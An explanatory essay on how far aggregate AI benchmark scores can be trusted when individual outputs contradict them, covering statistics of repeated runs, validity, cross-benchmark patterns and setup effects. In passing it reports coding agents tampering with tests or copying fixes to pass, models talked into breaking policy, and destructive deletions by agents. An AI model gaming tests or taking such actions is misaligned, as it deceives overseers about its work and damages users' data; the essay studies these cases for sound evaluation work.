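# How far to trust aggregate benchmark results when individual AI outputs contradict them

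## What does a benchmark score claim, and what would contradict it?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a procedure for marking the answers. AI developers, academics and government institutes run models on benchmarks to compare them and to follow progress. They usually publish an aggregate result, which is a single number that summarises many marked attempts, such as the percentage of tasks solved, the rate of harmful responses or a place in a ranking. People rely heavily on these results when deciding whether to release, fund or deploy AI systems. Yet people who read individual outputs keep finding some that seem inconsistent with the aggregate result. For example, a model near the top of a mathematics ranking gets a sum wrong that a child could do, or a coding system passes its tests by tampering with them. Whether such a case refutes the result, shows that it needs correcting or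 leaves it unaffected depends on what the result was meant to measure.

### From one item to an average

An item is one question or task in a benchmark, and a run is one attempt by a model at one item. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI developer Anthropic, gives the example of a coding item in which the model has to fix a login system that lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty.

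The run starts with a prompt containing the instructions. A language model on its own only produces text, so evaluators wrap it in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, prompts and a loop in which to act. The model uses the scaffold to open the login code, edit it, run it, read the error message and edit again, until it marks the job finished or reaches a limit on time, steps or cost. The transcript, which some evaluators call a log, is the full record of the run: the instructions, the model's messages and reasoning, its tool calls and its final output.

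The grader is the procedure that marks a run right or wrong. For the login item, the main grader is a pair of automated tests that check whether the repaired system rejects an empty password and a missing one. Other graders may compare an answer with a stored key, give the output to a second model with a marking scheme, or rely on a human expert. A good grader checks the actual result rather than relying on the model's account of it. Anthropic points out that when an agent (a model acting through a scaffold) says it has booked a flight, success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. A run scores 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, and the benchmark score is the average across runs.

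That last step discards a lot of information. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an exercise in which agents built on nine models attempted 71 hacking puzzles and produced 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel. An average pass rate reflects only whether each attempt succeeded.

The average also depends on the whole test setup, not just the model. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators reported both 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B, on the same multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU, because they ran the test with different software. Similarly, on one benchmark of reproducing scientific results, swapping one scaffold for another substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Anthropic's Claude Opus but lowered that of another.

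### Repeated runs

Models choose their words partly at random, so a model that passes an item today may fail it tomorrow. Evaluators deal with this by running each item several times, and two statistics summarise the repeats. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs at an item succeeds. pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k runs succeed. If every run at an item succeeds independently with probability p, then

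pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

At p = 75% and k = 3, pass@k is about 98% and pass^k is about 42%. At k = 10, at least one success is practically certain, but ten out of ten happens less than 6% of the time. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service from the company Sierra, introduced pass^k because a customer needs the right refund every time. A programmer with reliable tests can let a model try ten times and keep the version that works, so pass@k is the better guide for that purpose. Evaluators estimate both measures from n runs of each item, of which c succeed. They estimate pass^k as C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and average it over the items. Seven successes in ten runs give 35/120, or 29%, for k = 3.

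A steady model and an erratic one can have the same average score. Suppose one model always passes three quarters of the items and never passes the rest, while another passes every item three times out of four. Both score 75%, but their pass^3, the chance of passing an item on all three of three tries, is 75% for the steady model and 42% for the erratic one. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* reports, for example, that a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about reading small tables and one about spotting invalid arguments. Their results on the table questions varied less between runs of the same question, and more from one question to another, than their results on the argument questions.

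### How many failures a score already contains

Suppose a model passes 450 of 500 items, with one run at each. The score is 90%. A different selection of 500 similar items would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For items marked 0 or 1, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n),

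where p is the score and n the number of items. Here that is √(0.9 × 0.1/500) = 0.0134, or about 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 87.4% to 92.6%.

A model that scores 90% on 500 items has failed 50 of them, and anyone who reads the transcripts will find those failures. If the model's true rate is 90%, a fresh set of 500 items should produce about 50 more, give or take 13. The chance of no failures is around 1 in 10^23. Even a model with a true rate of 99% should fail about five items in 500, so a failure by itself doesn't contradict a high score.

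Another aggregate result could contradict the benchmark score. If a second set of 500 items, drawn in the same way, produced 100 failures, the two scores would differ by ten points. The standard error of that difference would be about 2.2 points, so chance would be a poor explanation.

The phrase "drawn in the same way" is an important condition. Miller treats the items as independent draws from a large unseen population of possible questions. Many benchmarks break that assumption by asking several questions about one passage, or by translating one question into ten languages. A model that misreads the passage may get all the questions about it wrong. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 when he accounted for such clusters, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula. In the extreme case where the example's 500 items form 50 groups of ten and the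 model gets each group either all right or all wrong, the standard error rises from 1.3 points to 4.2.

A score can also describe either performance on the benchmark's own questions, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy, or performance on the wider set of similar questions, which it calls generalized accuracy. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because the benchmark's makers could have picked different questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark even when the evidence doesn't show that they differ on the wider set. A score of 90% is an estimate that the model, with the same scaffold and grader, would pass about nine in ten similar questions, but it doesn't show which ones the model would fail.

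### Three inferences from a score

Most people want to know what the model can do and whether to use it, rather than how it performs on 500 particular items or even on the population those items represent. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes three inferences that readers make: from score to capability, from capability to usefulness in practice, and from capability to safe conduct. Each raises a question of validity, the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it.

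A benchmark score can overstate or understate a model's capability. Coding agents have found a later version of the code in a project's version history and copied the fix, so passing was little evidence of skill. In the AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, one agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30%. Refusals count as failures in a pass rate, even though a model that declines to break into a system may be able to do it.

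Even a real capability may be of little use outside the test. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that the maintainers of software projects would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports. The code passes the tests, but maintainers also have to read it and keep it working.

Safe conduct is also separate from capability, since a capable agent can do damage while reaching a correct result or while failing. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 airline tasks from *τ-bench* in which a simulated customer presses for something company policy forbids. Two older models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had roughly equal pass^5 on the benchmark, yet the customer talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Thirteen tasks are too few to estimate that ratio precisely, but they are enough to show that models with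 equal scores can differ in how safely they behave.

Where one inference ends and the next begins depends on what the evaluator set out to measure. If a test of general hacking ability cuts agents off after a small amount of text, the score understates the capability. If the test is meant to cover only agents with that limit, the score is accurate, and the remaining question is whether real attackers would accept the same limit. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), joint guidance from ten governments' testing bodies through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they run anything. That definition limits what they may claim. The standard error covers only sampling variation, so a benchmark with 50,000 items and a tiny standard error can still measure the wrong thing.

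### Four kinds of apparent contradiction

The invented model with 450 passes out of 500 can serve to sort the cases that readers bring against a score.

Suppose the benchmark is mostly competition mathematics, and one of the 50 failures is an item asking how long a shop stays open if it opens at nine in the morning and closes at five. The model answers seven hours. This item is far easier than those the model passes, but the average already includes the failure. The failure casts doubt on the readers' own assumption that anyone who can do the hard items can do the easy ones. That assumption is fairly reliable for people taking exams, but less reliable for models. When NIST analysed 22 models on a set of difficult science questions, the questions' difficulty for the models was only weakly related to the difficulty their writers had assigned. The writers may also have misjudged the difficulty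 for humans.

A different problem arises if the model rewrites the two tests so that they always pass, instead of fixing the login system. The grader records a 1 even though the model hasn't repaired the system. A run is rule-breaking if it gains its score by exploiting a flaw in the test or using a forbidden method; many writers call this cheating or reward hacking. A model can also pass without solving the task or breaking any rules, for example by guessing correctly among four options. If 20 of the 450 passes came from tampering, counting them as failures would lower the score to 86%, below the bottom of the confidence interval.

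The grader can also err the other way and mark a right answer wrong. For example, the answer key gives "3,200 metres", the model writes "3.2 km", and the grader rejects the answer because it compares the text character by character. If 20 of the 50 failures were really correct answers, the true score would be 94%. If the grader had also passed 20 wrong answers, the true score would still be 90%, even though 40 runs were marked incorrectly. Marking errors tend to come in batches, because a grader that rejects kilometres once will reject them every time. How far one transcript should move the estimate therefore depends on how many other runs were mismarked for the same reason.

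The last kind is a harmful act by a model with a low measured rate of harm. For example, a model might take a destructive action in 1 of 1,000 runs of a developer's safety test, then delete a small firm's customer records after release. If users start 200,000 sessions that resemble the test, a rate of 0.1% implies about 200 destructive actions, and the deletion is one of them. It would count against the measured rate if such actions turned out to be much more common, or if the model behaved differently in the test than in use. Often, though, the deletion only contradicts a reader's assumption that "rarely" meant "never badly". A rate measures how often something happens, not how much damage it does. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of two coding agents that both fail a task and score zero, though one made a small syntax error and the other deleted an entire branch of the project.

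### Reporting item by item

A reader needs the item, the output and the mark to sort a case into one of these kinds, because the average alone is not enough. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) argued this before most current agent benchmarks existed. One of its examples was a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. The system misclassified darker-skinned women 34.5% of the time and lighter-skinned men 0.8% of the time, so the average described neither group. Another was a breast-cancer screening system that outperformed six radiologists overall but missed several cancers that all six had caught.

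Burnell and colleagues asked researchers to break results down by the features that affect performance, to design and annotate benchmarks so that others can do the same, and to publish every system's result on every item. They cited an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full. They named HELM, a suite of language-model tests whose makers released results for each item, as a model to follow.

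Several prominent agent leaderboards, including SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, have begun to release transcripts along with scores. But *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports that item-level data is rarely shared and is routinely discarded once someone has computed the average. The paper introduced an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items, and its first analyses found patterns that averages conceal. In one test of basic deduction, where the answer is always an animal, the items clustered by which animal was correct, and the models apparently differed partly in how readily they answered "wolf". To address the objection that developers could train on published items, the paper suggests held-out items, restricted access and delayed release.

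Batzner and colleagues' shared format covers results for more than 22,000 models but leaves item-level outputs optional. Even the averages are often published without the details needed to check them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited about 102,000 public results and found that 96.5% of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. In the 180 pairs where a developer and an outside evaluator had both published scores, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

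## Do patterns across benchmarks justify confidence about a new task?

The best argument for relying on aggregate results is that models' scores on different benchmarks tend to be correlated. A model that does well at competition mathematics usually does well at repairing software too. If the correlation is strong enough, a few of a model's scores are enough to make a good guess at the others, including scores on tests that nobody has run yet.

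### A few numbers predict most of the table

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered only 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. To test whether known scores could predict missing ones, they hid half of each model's scores and used a program called BenchPress to predict them. BenchPress starts from the general level of the model's scores and of the benchmark's scores, then adds a correction built from two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark. Its median error was 4.6 points.

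A harder test used 27 newly released models. For each one, BenchPress learned the pattern from a table that predated the model's release, then used five of the model's scores to predict the rest. The median error was 4.83 points, hardly worse than before.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also looked for factors, which are weighted combinations of scores that capture how models differ. In parts of the table with no gaps, two factors accounted for more than 90% of the variation. Those parts are small, with one covering 42 models on four benchmarks and another covering only six models on 13. With four benchmarks, the two leading factors must account for at least half of the variation, so the test with hidden scores is better evidence. The main factor amounts to general capability, since all 133 benchmarks contribute to it in the same direction and the strongest recent models score highest on it. The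 other factor separates subjects, with coding and long documents towards one end and web search and competition mathematics towards the other.

Public scores come from many parties who test in different ways. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, avoided that problem by running all the tests themselves, with eight models, each in two scaffolds, on 54 benchmarks. A single factor again accounted for most of the variation. They also measured rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when the orders are reversed. They found twelve benchmarks such that every other benchmark had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the twelve. The exceptions to the general pattern were specialised tests such as FinanceAgent and LabBench, whose results were hard to predict from the other benchmarks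 regardless of the tests' difficulty.

These correlations partly reflect the choice of models. Shi and colleagues' eight models ranged from the small GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and almost any test will separate those two. Among models of similar strength, the shared factor explains less of the variation in scores, and the peculiarities of each benchmark explain more. A five-point error also matters more near the top of the scale. If BenchPress predicts 90% and the true score is 85%, the model fails 50% more tasks than predicted.

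### One curve for all benchmarks

BenchPress fills gaps in a table. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted a single scale for models and benchmarks, so that readers could compare two models that had never taken the same test. They assumed that a model's score depends on how far its capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

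C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that differs between benchmarks. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that stays near 0% while the benchmark is far too hard for the model, climbs as capability approaches difficulty, reaches 50% where the two are equal, and flattens out near 100%. α is large when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then brings most of them within reach at once. Mixing easy and hard tasks makes α smaller and the climb gentler.

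Ho and colleagues estimate the capability of GPT-4 at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 4, GPT-5's predicted score is σ(4 × (2.65 − 2.1)) = σ(2.2), or 90%. The same calculation gives 49% for GPT-4.5 and 12% for GPT-4.

Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them from 1,324 known scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted these values to minimize the squared differences between the predicted and known scores. A mild penalty kept the estimates from becoming extreme. Many sets of values give the same predictions, because the predicted scores don't change if every capability and difficulty shifts by the same amount, or if the scale is stretched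 and the slopes shrink to match. They therefore fixed one benchmark, a set of language puzzles named WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and measured everything else relative to it.

They judged the fit by R², the share of the variation in a benchmark's scores that the curve accounts for. It averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40, which is good for a formula with one number per model. But the curve was fitted to these same scores, so the result is weaker evidence about forecasting than BenchPress's test on hidden scores. The capability estimates also tracked a separate measure from the evaluation organisation METR, the length of task that models can complete.

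The prediction errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem version of SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the curve predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that includes images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the two developers optimise for different things. If a user's new task falls in one of those areas, the score for that area is a better guide than the general index.

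The index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty would double its weight without adding any questions. The curve is fitted to averages. For MMLU, it uses a model's accuracy over about 16,000 questions, not its results on individual questions.

### Rankings hold up better than scores

Even when a predicted score is inaccurate, the predicted order of the models may still be right. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* gives the example of ImageNet, a benchmark in which a program has to name what a photograph shows. Developers had competed on it for years when Recht and colleagues built a new test set for it in 2019. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new set, but the systems stayed in almost exactly the same order.

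Koyejo concludes that a benchmark can guide development without certifying that a system is good enough. A developer choosing between two designs only needs to know which is better, but someone deciding whether to release a system needs to know how well it performs. A ranking doesn't show that, because three models scoring 95%, 90% and 85% rank in the same order as three scoring 65%, 60% and 55%.

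The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that model rankings can hold across very different datasets. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in size but differed from it as much as possible in everything else. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch and got the same ranking as on ImageNet. But accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets. Hardt therefore regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

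He doesn't extend that confidence to language models. Their training data comes from the internet, so testers cannot control how much a model has trained on material like the test, and a weaker model that has trained on more of it can outscore a better one. Many rankings also combine results from several tasks, which makes them sensitive to irrelevant changes. Suppose a leaderboard adds up each model's places on three tasks, and the lowest total wins. Model A comes first, first and second, for a total of 4. Model B comes second, second and first, for a total of 5. Two weak models then join, finishing last on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's total rises to 6 while B's stays at 5, so B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed.

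Tests of the same subject can also rank models very differently. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) compared two sources of questions about the Hindu religion. Models at the top on a multiple-choice test fell nearly to the bottom when they had to complete passages of text instead.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried to reduce such conflicts between benchmark rankings. They gave every model the same extra training for a benchmark before testing it on that benchmark, and the rankings from different benchmarks agreed more closely. The resulting rankings compare what models could do after equal preparation, so someone who will use a model without that training still has to deal with the conflicting rankings. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt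 considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

### The same model in a different setup

Scores and rankings also depend on how testers run a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmark tests, found that changing the scaffold alone moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. On simpler tests, the wording of the prompt mattered less. One open model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond under different prompts and settings, and chance could explain a spread of that size because the test has only 198 science questions.

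The company that hosts a model can matter even more. Several companies sell access to the same open models, and Epoch AI found that some of them returned empty answers, cut answers short or rejected requests, which its comparison counted as failures. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one model, GLM-4.6, scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some companies and below 40% through others. The low score is a fair forecast for customers of the unreliable companies, but it badly understates the model's own ability.

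Shi and colleagues' experiment suggests that the model usually matters more than the scaffold. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they found that the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffold. But their models varied widely in ability. When two leading models are only a few points apart, a change of scaffold can reverse their order.

An audit of cybersecurity tests shows how far scoring methods can move a result. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, examined eight benchmarks with ten models. One of the benchmarks consists of 30,000 questions on security, and testers can score its multiple-choice items in two ways. They can let the model write an answer and have software pick out the chosen letter, or they can skip the writing and check which option the model gives the highest probability.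 Google's Gemma-4 scored 45.7% by the written method and 86.6% by the probability method. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 went the other way:

| Model | Written answer | Highest-probability option |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 45.7% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 85.9% | 59.2% |

Qwen3.6 leads by 40 points in the first column, but Gemma-4 leads by 27 in the second, so a buyer who saw only one column would miss that the ranking reverses. Berriche and colleagues don't consider either method better in general, because each measures a different interaction between the model and the test software. The written method is closer to how someone would use the model if they plan to read its written answers. But even that score may be too low, because a human reader would understand many answers that the software fails to pick out.

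Other differences in the audit came from plain errors. One benchmark limited answers to five tokens (words or pieces of words), but the service hosting GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed and the model scored 0.3%. With the higher limit, it scored 81.4%.

The researchers then reran all eight benchmarks with settings as uniform as the tests allowed. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. The rank correlation between the old and new orders ranged from 0.73 to −0.47, so the order partly reversed on one benchmark. Yet a single factor accounted for 95.25% of the variation across the audit's 23 tasks. Both findings can hold because the factor mostly captures the large gap between strong and weak models, while models close together can swap places without affecting it much. But a model that formats its answers in a way the software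 cannot read may lose points on many tasks at once, which would look like a general lack of ability in a table of scores.

### What the shared pattern measures

Psychologists have a standard way to check what a test measures. Its results should agree with those of other tests of the same trait (convergent validity) and agree less with those of tests of different traits (discriminant validity). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They labelled each benchmark with the concept its makers meant to measure. Seventeen benchmarks covered four capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 covered seven aspects of safety, such as bias and refusal. They ran up to 1,000 items from each, dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems, and compared how the other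 48 ranked the models.

Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models similarly, but rankings from benchmarks with different labels often agreed just as closely. A high score on a "reasoning" test was therefore little evidence of reasoning as distinct from knowledge. Only the summarisation rankings were distinct from those for other capabilities. Rankings from safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed weakly or not at all.

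Desai and colleagues also checked this with individual items. For a pair of benchmarks, they hid 20% of the results and predicted them with a formula much like the Rosetta Stone curve, in which the chance of a pass depends on the model's ability minus the item's difficulty. One version used a single ability per model for both benchmarks, and the other used a separate ability for each benchmark. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

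If reasoning and knowledge were clearly distinct, allowing for separate abilities should help when one benchmark tests reasoning and the other tests knowledge. It raised the AUC by only 0.011 on average for these pairs, less than the 0.016 it added for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. The method can detect a real difference, since allowing for separate abilities added 0.062 when one benchmark tested refusal of harmful requests and the other tested refusal of harmless ones.

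The format of the test explained part of the agreement. In a joint estimate of both effects, sharing a format, such as multiple choice or free answers marked by another model, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. A benchmark could also measure something other than its stated concept. One item in BBQ, a test of social bias, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may one that reasons carelessly. The model rankings from BBQ's accuracy scores were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests.

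Strong correlation doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing. Among children of different ages, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. The same may be true of models, since newer and larger ones tend to be better at both reasoning and knowledge. Desai and colleagues note that they did not remove the effect of general ability before comparing concepts. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, found signs that the two can vary separately. Across 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on model size, while models built to reason step by step did better at quantitative and logical problems. A small reasoning model could therefore have a respectable general score and still lack the facts a particular task requires.

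### From an average to one task

A pattern among averages can also fail to hold for individual cases. For example, three models might write answers averaging 200, 400 and 600 words and score 50%, 70% and 90%, so that longer answers go with better scores across models. But the best model may write more when a question is hard, so that the shorter half of its answers are right 97% of the time and the longer half 83%, which still averages 90%. Someone who saw only the three models' averages might wrongly trust that model's longer answers more than its shorter ones. This would be an example of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from a relationship between groups.

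Models with higher average scores in mathematics also tend to have higher average scores in coding. This correlation doesn't mean that a model which has just solved a hard mathematics problem will get the next coding task right.

The Rosetta Stone curve predicted that GPT-5 would score 90% on an invented benchmark. Suppose the benchmark has 1,000 office tasks and the prediction is exactly right, so GPT-5 passes 900 and fails 100. The failures might be spread evenly over every kind of task, or they might all be among the 120 tasks that involve a scanned table. In the second case, GPT-5 passes only 20 of the scanned-table tasks (17%) and all 880 of the others. The curve predicts only the overall score, which is 90% in both cases.

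A firm now wants to know whether the model will correctly enter an invoice from a supplier in Portugal, which arrives as a scanned table. Suppose the failures do lie among the scanned tables, and that 50 of the 1,000 tasks are in Portuguese, four of them with scanned tables. The firm could then use any of these success rates:

| Group of tasks | Passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All office tasks | 900 of 1,000 | 90% |
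| Tasks in Portuguese | 49 of 50 | 98% |
| Tasks with a scanned table | 20 of 120 | 17% |
| Portuguese tasks with a scanned table | 3 of 4 | 75% |

The invoice belongs to all four groups, and the arithmetic is correct in each. This is the reference class problem. A single case belongs to many classes with different rates, and the rates alone don't determine which class to use. The narrowest class seems the most relevant, but it has only four tasks. With three passes out of four, the 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate runs from 19% to 99%. Narrowing the class further, to invoices from this supplier in this layout, would leave no data.

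The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that versions of the problem affect all the leading interpretations of probability, not just those that treat it as a frequency. He took conditional probability as basic, so a probability is always relative to some description of the case. On this view, the firm has to decide which facts about the invoice task matter, and it cannot settle that from a benchmark average.

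The 90% score is still useful to a company whose mix of tasks matches the benchmark's, because the company can budget for checking and correcting the failures. A company that sends only scanned invoices should expect the model to fail on most of them.

### Predicting single items

To predict better than the average score allows, a forecaster needs information about the individual item. Zhou and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1's score of 79.8% on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, barely helps predict whether the model will solve a particular problem, even one known to be very easy. A forecaster who always predicted success would still be right on about 80% of problems like those in the test, but would miss every failure.

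Formulas such as the one Desai and colleagues used do distinguish between items, because they estimate each item's difficulty from other models' results. A new task has no such results, so Zhou and colleagues use its content to estimate what it demands. They wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field and understanding other people's beliefs, each running from 0 to 5 or more. A language model then rated 16,108 items from existing benchmarks on every scale. The researchers estimated a tested model's ability on the same scales from its results on those items. In a simplified case with four scales, a model might have abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task might demand 0, 4, 1 and 0. The forecast is that the model will fail, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2.

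One of the scales measures how much work an item involves. If a model gets a single addition right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets ten in a row right only 82% of the time. An exercise that requires all ten is therefore harder to pass than a single addition, even if each addition in it is no harder.

Using these ratings, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict whether a given model would pass a given item. It outperformed programs that used the items' text instead of the ratings, by the widest margin on kinds of tasks and benchmarks missing from its training data. Performance on such unseen tasks is the right test for anyone with a new task. The forecast is still a pass rate for a reference class, now tasks with similar ratings, and it will be wrong if something the scales leave out decides the outcome.

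An imperfect forecast of this kind can still be useful. Suppose a program sorts the 1,000 office tasks by risk, and 70 of the 100 failures are among the 200 tasks it ranks riskiest. If staff do those 200 themselves, the model fails 30 of the remaining 800, so its failure rate drops from 10% to under 4%. Staff could not have identified those 200 tasks from the benchmark score alone.

An easier approach is to ask the model itself. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python coding tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its overall success rate. The experiment also used AUC to measure how well the estimates separated the tasks each model passed from those it failed. Most Claude models did worse on this measure than several Llama and GPT models, although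 only the Claude family showed a trend of improvement. The models gave their estimates without step-by-step reasoning, because a reasoning model could have solved the whole task first. The results therefore apply to quick estimates about short tasks, and a model with time to reason might judge its chances better.

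## Why do models with near-perfect scores still fail easy questions?

Part of the reason is that a steady model and an erratic one can have the same high average. At an average of 90%, an erratic model with a 0.9 chance of passing each item has a pass^4 (the chance of passing an item on all four attempts) of 0.9^4 = 0.656, while a steady model that always passes the same 90% of items has a pass^4 of 0.9.

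These two models are the extremes. For a model with an average score of p, pass^k is lowest when the model has the same chance of passing every item, which gives p^k. It is highest when the model always passes some items and always fails the rest, which gives p. The range widens as k grows. With an average of 90% and 16 runs, pass^k can be anywhere from 19% to 90%.

Running the whole benchmark a second time distinguishes the steady model from the erratic one. Each model fails about 50 of the 500 items in each run. The steady model fails the same 50 both times, but only about five of the erratic model's failures in the second run are items it failed in the first.

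Real models fall somewhere between being equally likely to fail any question and always failing the same ones. *CrossProjection* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can match locations across different drawings of a building, asked each model the same 96 questions twice. One model, Terra, got 46 right in each run, but ten of its answers went from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. It was therefore right in both runs on 36 questions and wrong in both on 40. With the same score, a model equally likely to get any question right would have been right in both runs on about 22, and a model whose results never changed would have been right in both on 46.

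*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar mixture of luck and task differences among agents that attempted each task five times. They passed 19.3% of single runs. If every task had offered the same chance, they would have passed all five runs on about one task in 3,700. They did so on 13.8% of tasks, so success depended mostly on the task. Luck still mattered, since they passed all five runs on only 12 of the 24 tasks they passed at least once.

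But a model can give the same wrong answer every time. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, notes that the share of cases on which all of a model's attempts agree is pass^k plus the share on which they agree on a wrong answer. In *CrossProjection*, a model called Sol had to pick out first one and then the other of two nearly mirrored bedrooms at opposite ends of one floor. It chose the same bedroom in all 12 responses, so it was right about one and wrong about the other every time. A user who repeated the question to check the answer would have been reassured whether it was right or wrong.

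### An exam of easy questions

Developers often treat a benchmark as finished when the best models reach about 95%, assuming that the remaining failures are mostly faulty questions. Vendrow and colleagues tested that assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) by correcting or removing the faulty items in samples from 15 well-known benchmarks, so that a reliable model should score 100%. Leading models still got some primary-school word problems wrong.

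In November 2026, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that covers images as well as text and scores models on repeated runs. It has 544 prompts in 20 categories, such as counting, simple arithmetic and following instructions. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

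*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes 136 families of four prompts, each with a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic. The testers ran every prompt six times, without web search or code. Family pass^4 is the share of families in which a model gives 16 correct answers out of 16, four for each prompt. This is a severe standard, because under the usual counting formula for pass^k, a single wrong answer in a prompt's six runs cuts that prompt's pass^4 from 1 to C(5,4)/C(6,4) = 5/15, and the family loses two thirds of its credit.

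The top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, which gives credit for solving a family at least once, but they averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on family pass^4 with 92.4%. Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which was outside the top five, scored 73.7%. The lowest score was 18.6%. Because there are only 136 families, Astra's score has a sampling error of up to about 4.5 points either way.

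Astra's two scores also imply that its mistakes were concentrated in a small number of families. It got 97.8% of single answers right. If every answer had carried the same independent 2.2% risk of error, Astra would have completed only 0.978^16 = 70% of families without a mistake. At the other extreme, if all the errors had come from 12 prompts that the model always fails, each in a different family, family pass^4 would have been 124/136, or 91%. The actual result, 92.4%, is close to that second figure. The two scores can't show whether Astra failed on just one variant in each of those families or was unreliable on all four prompts.

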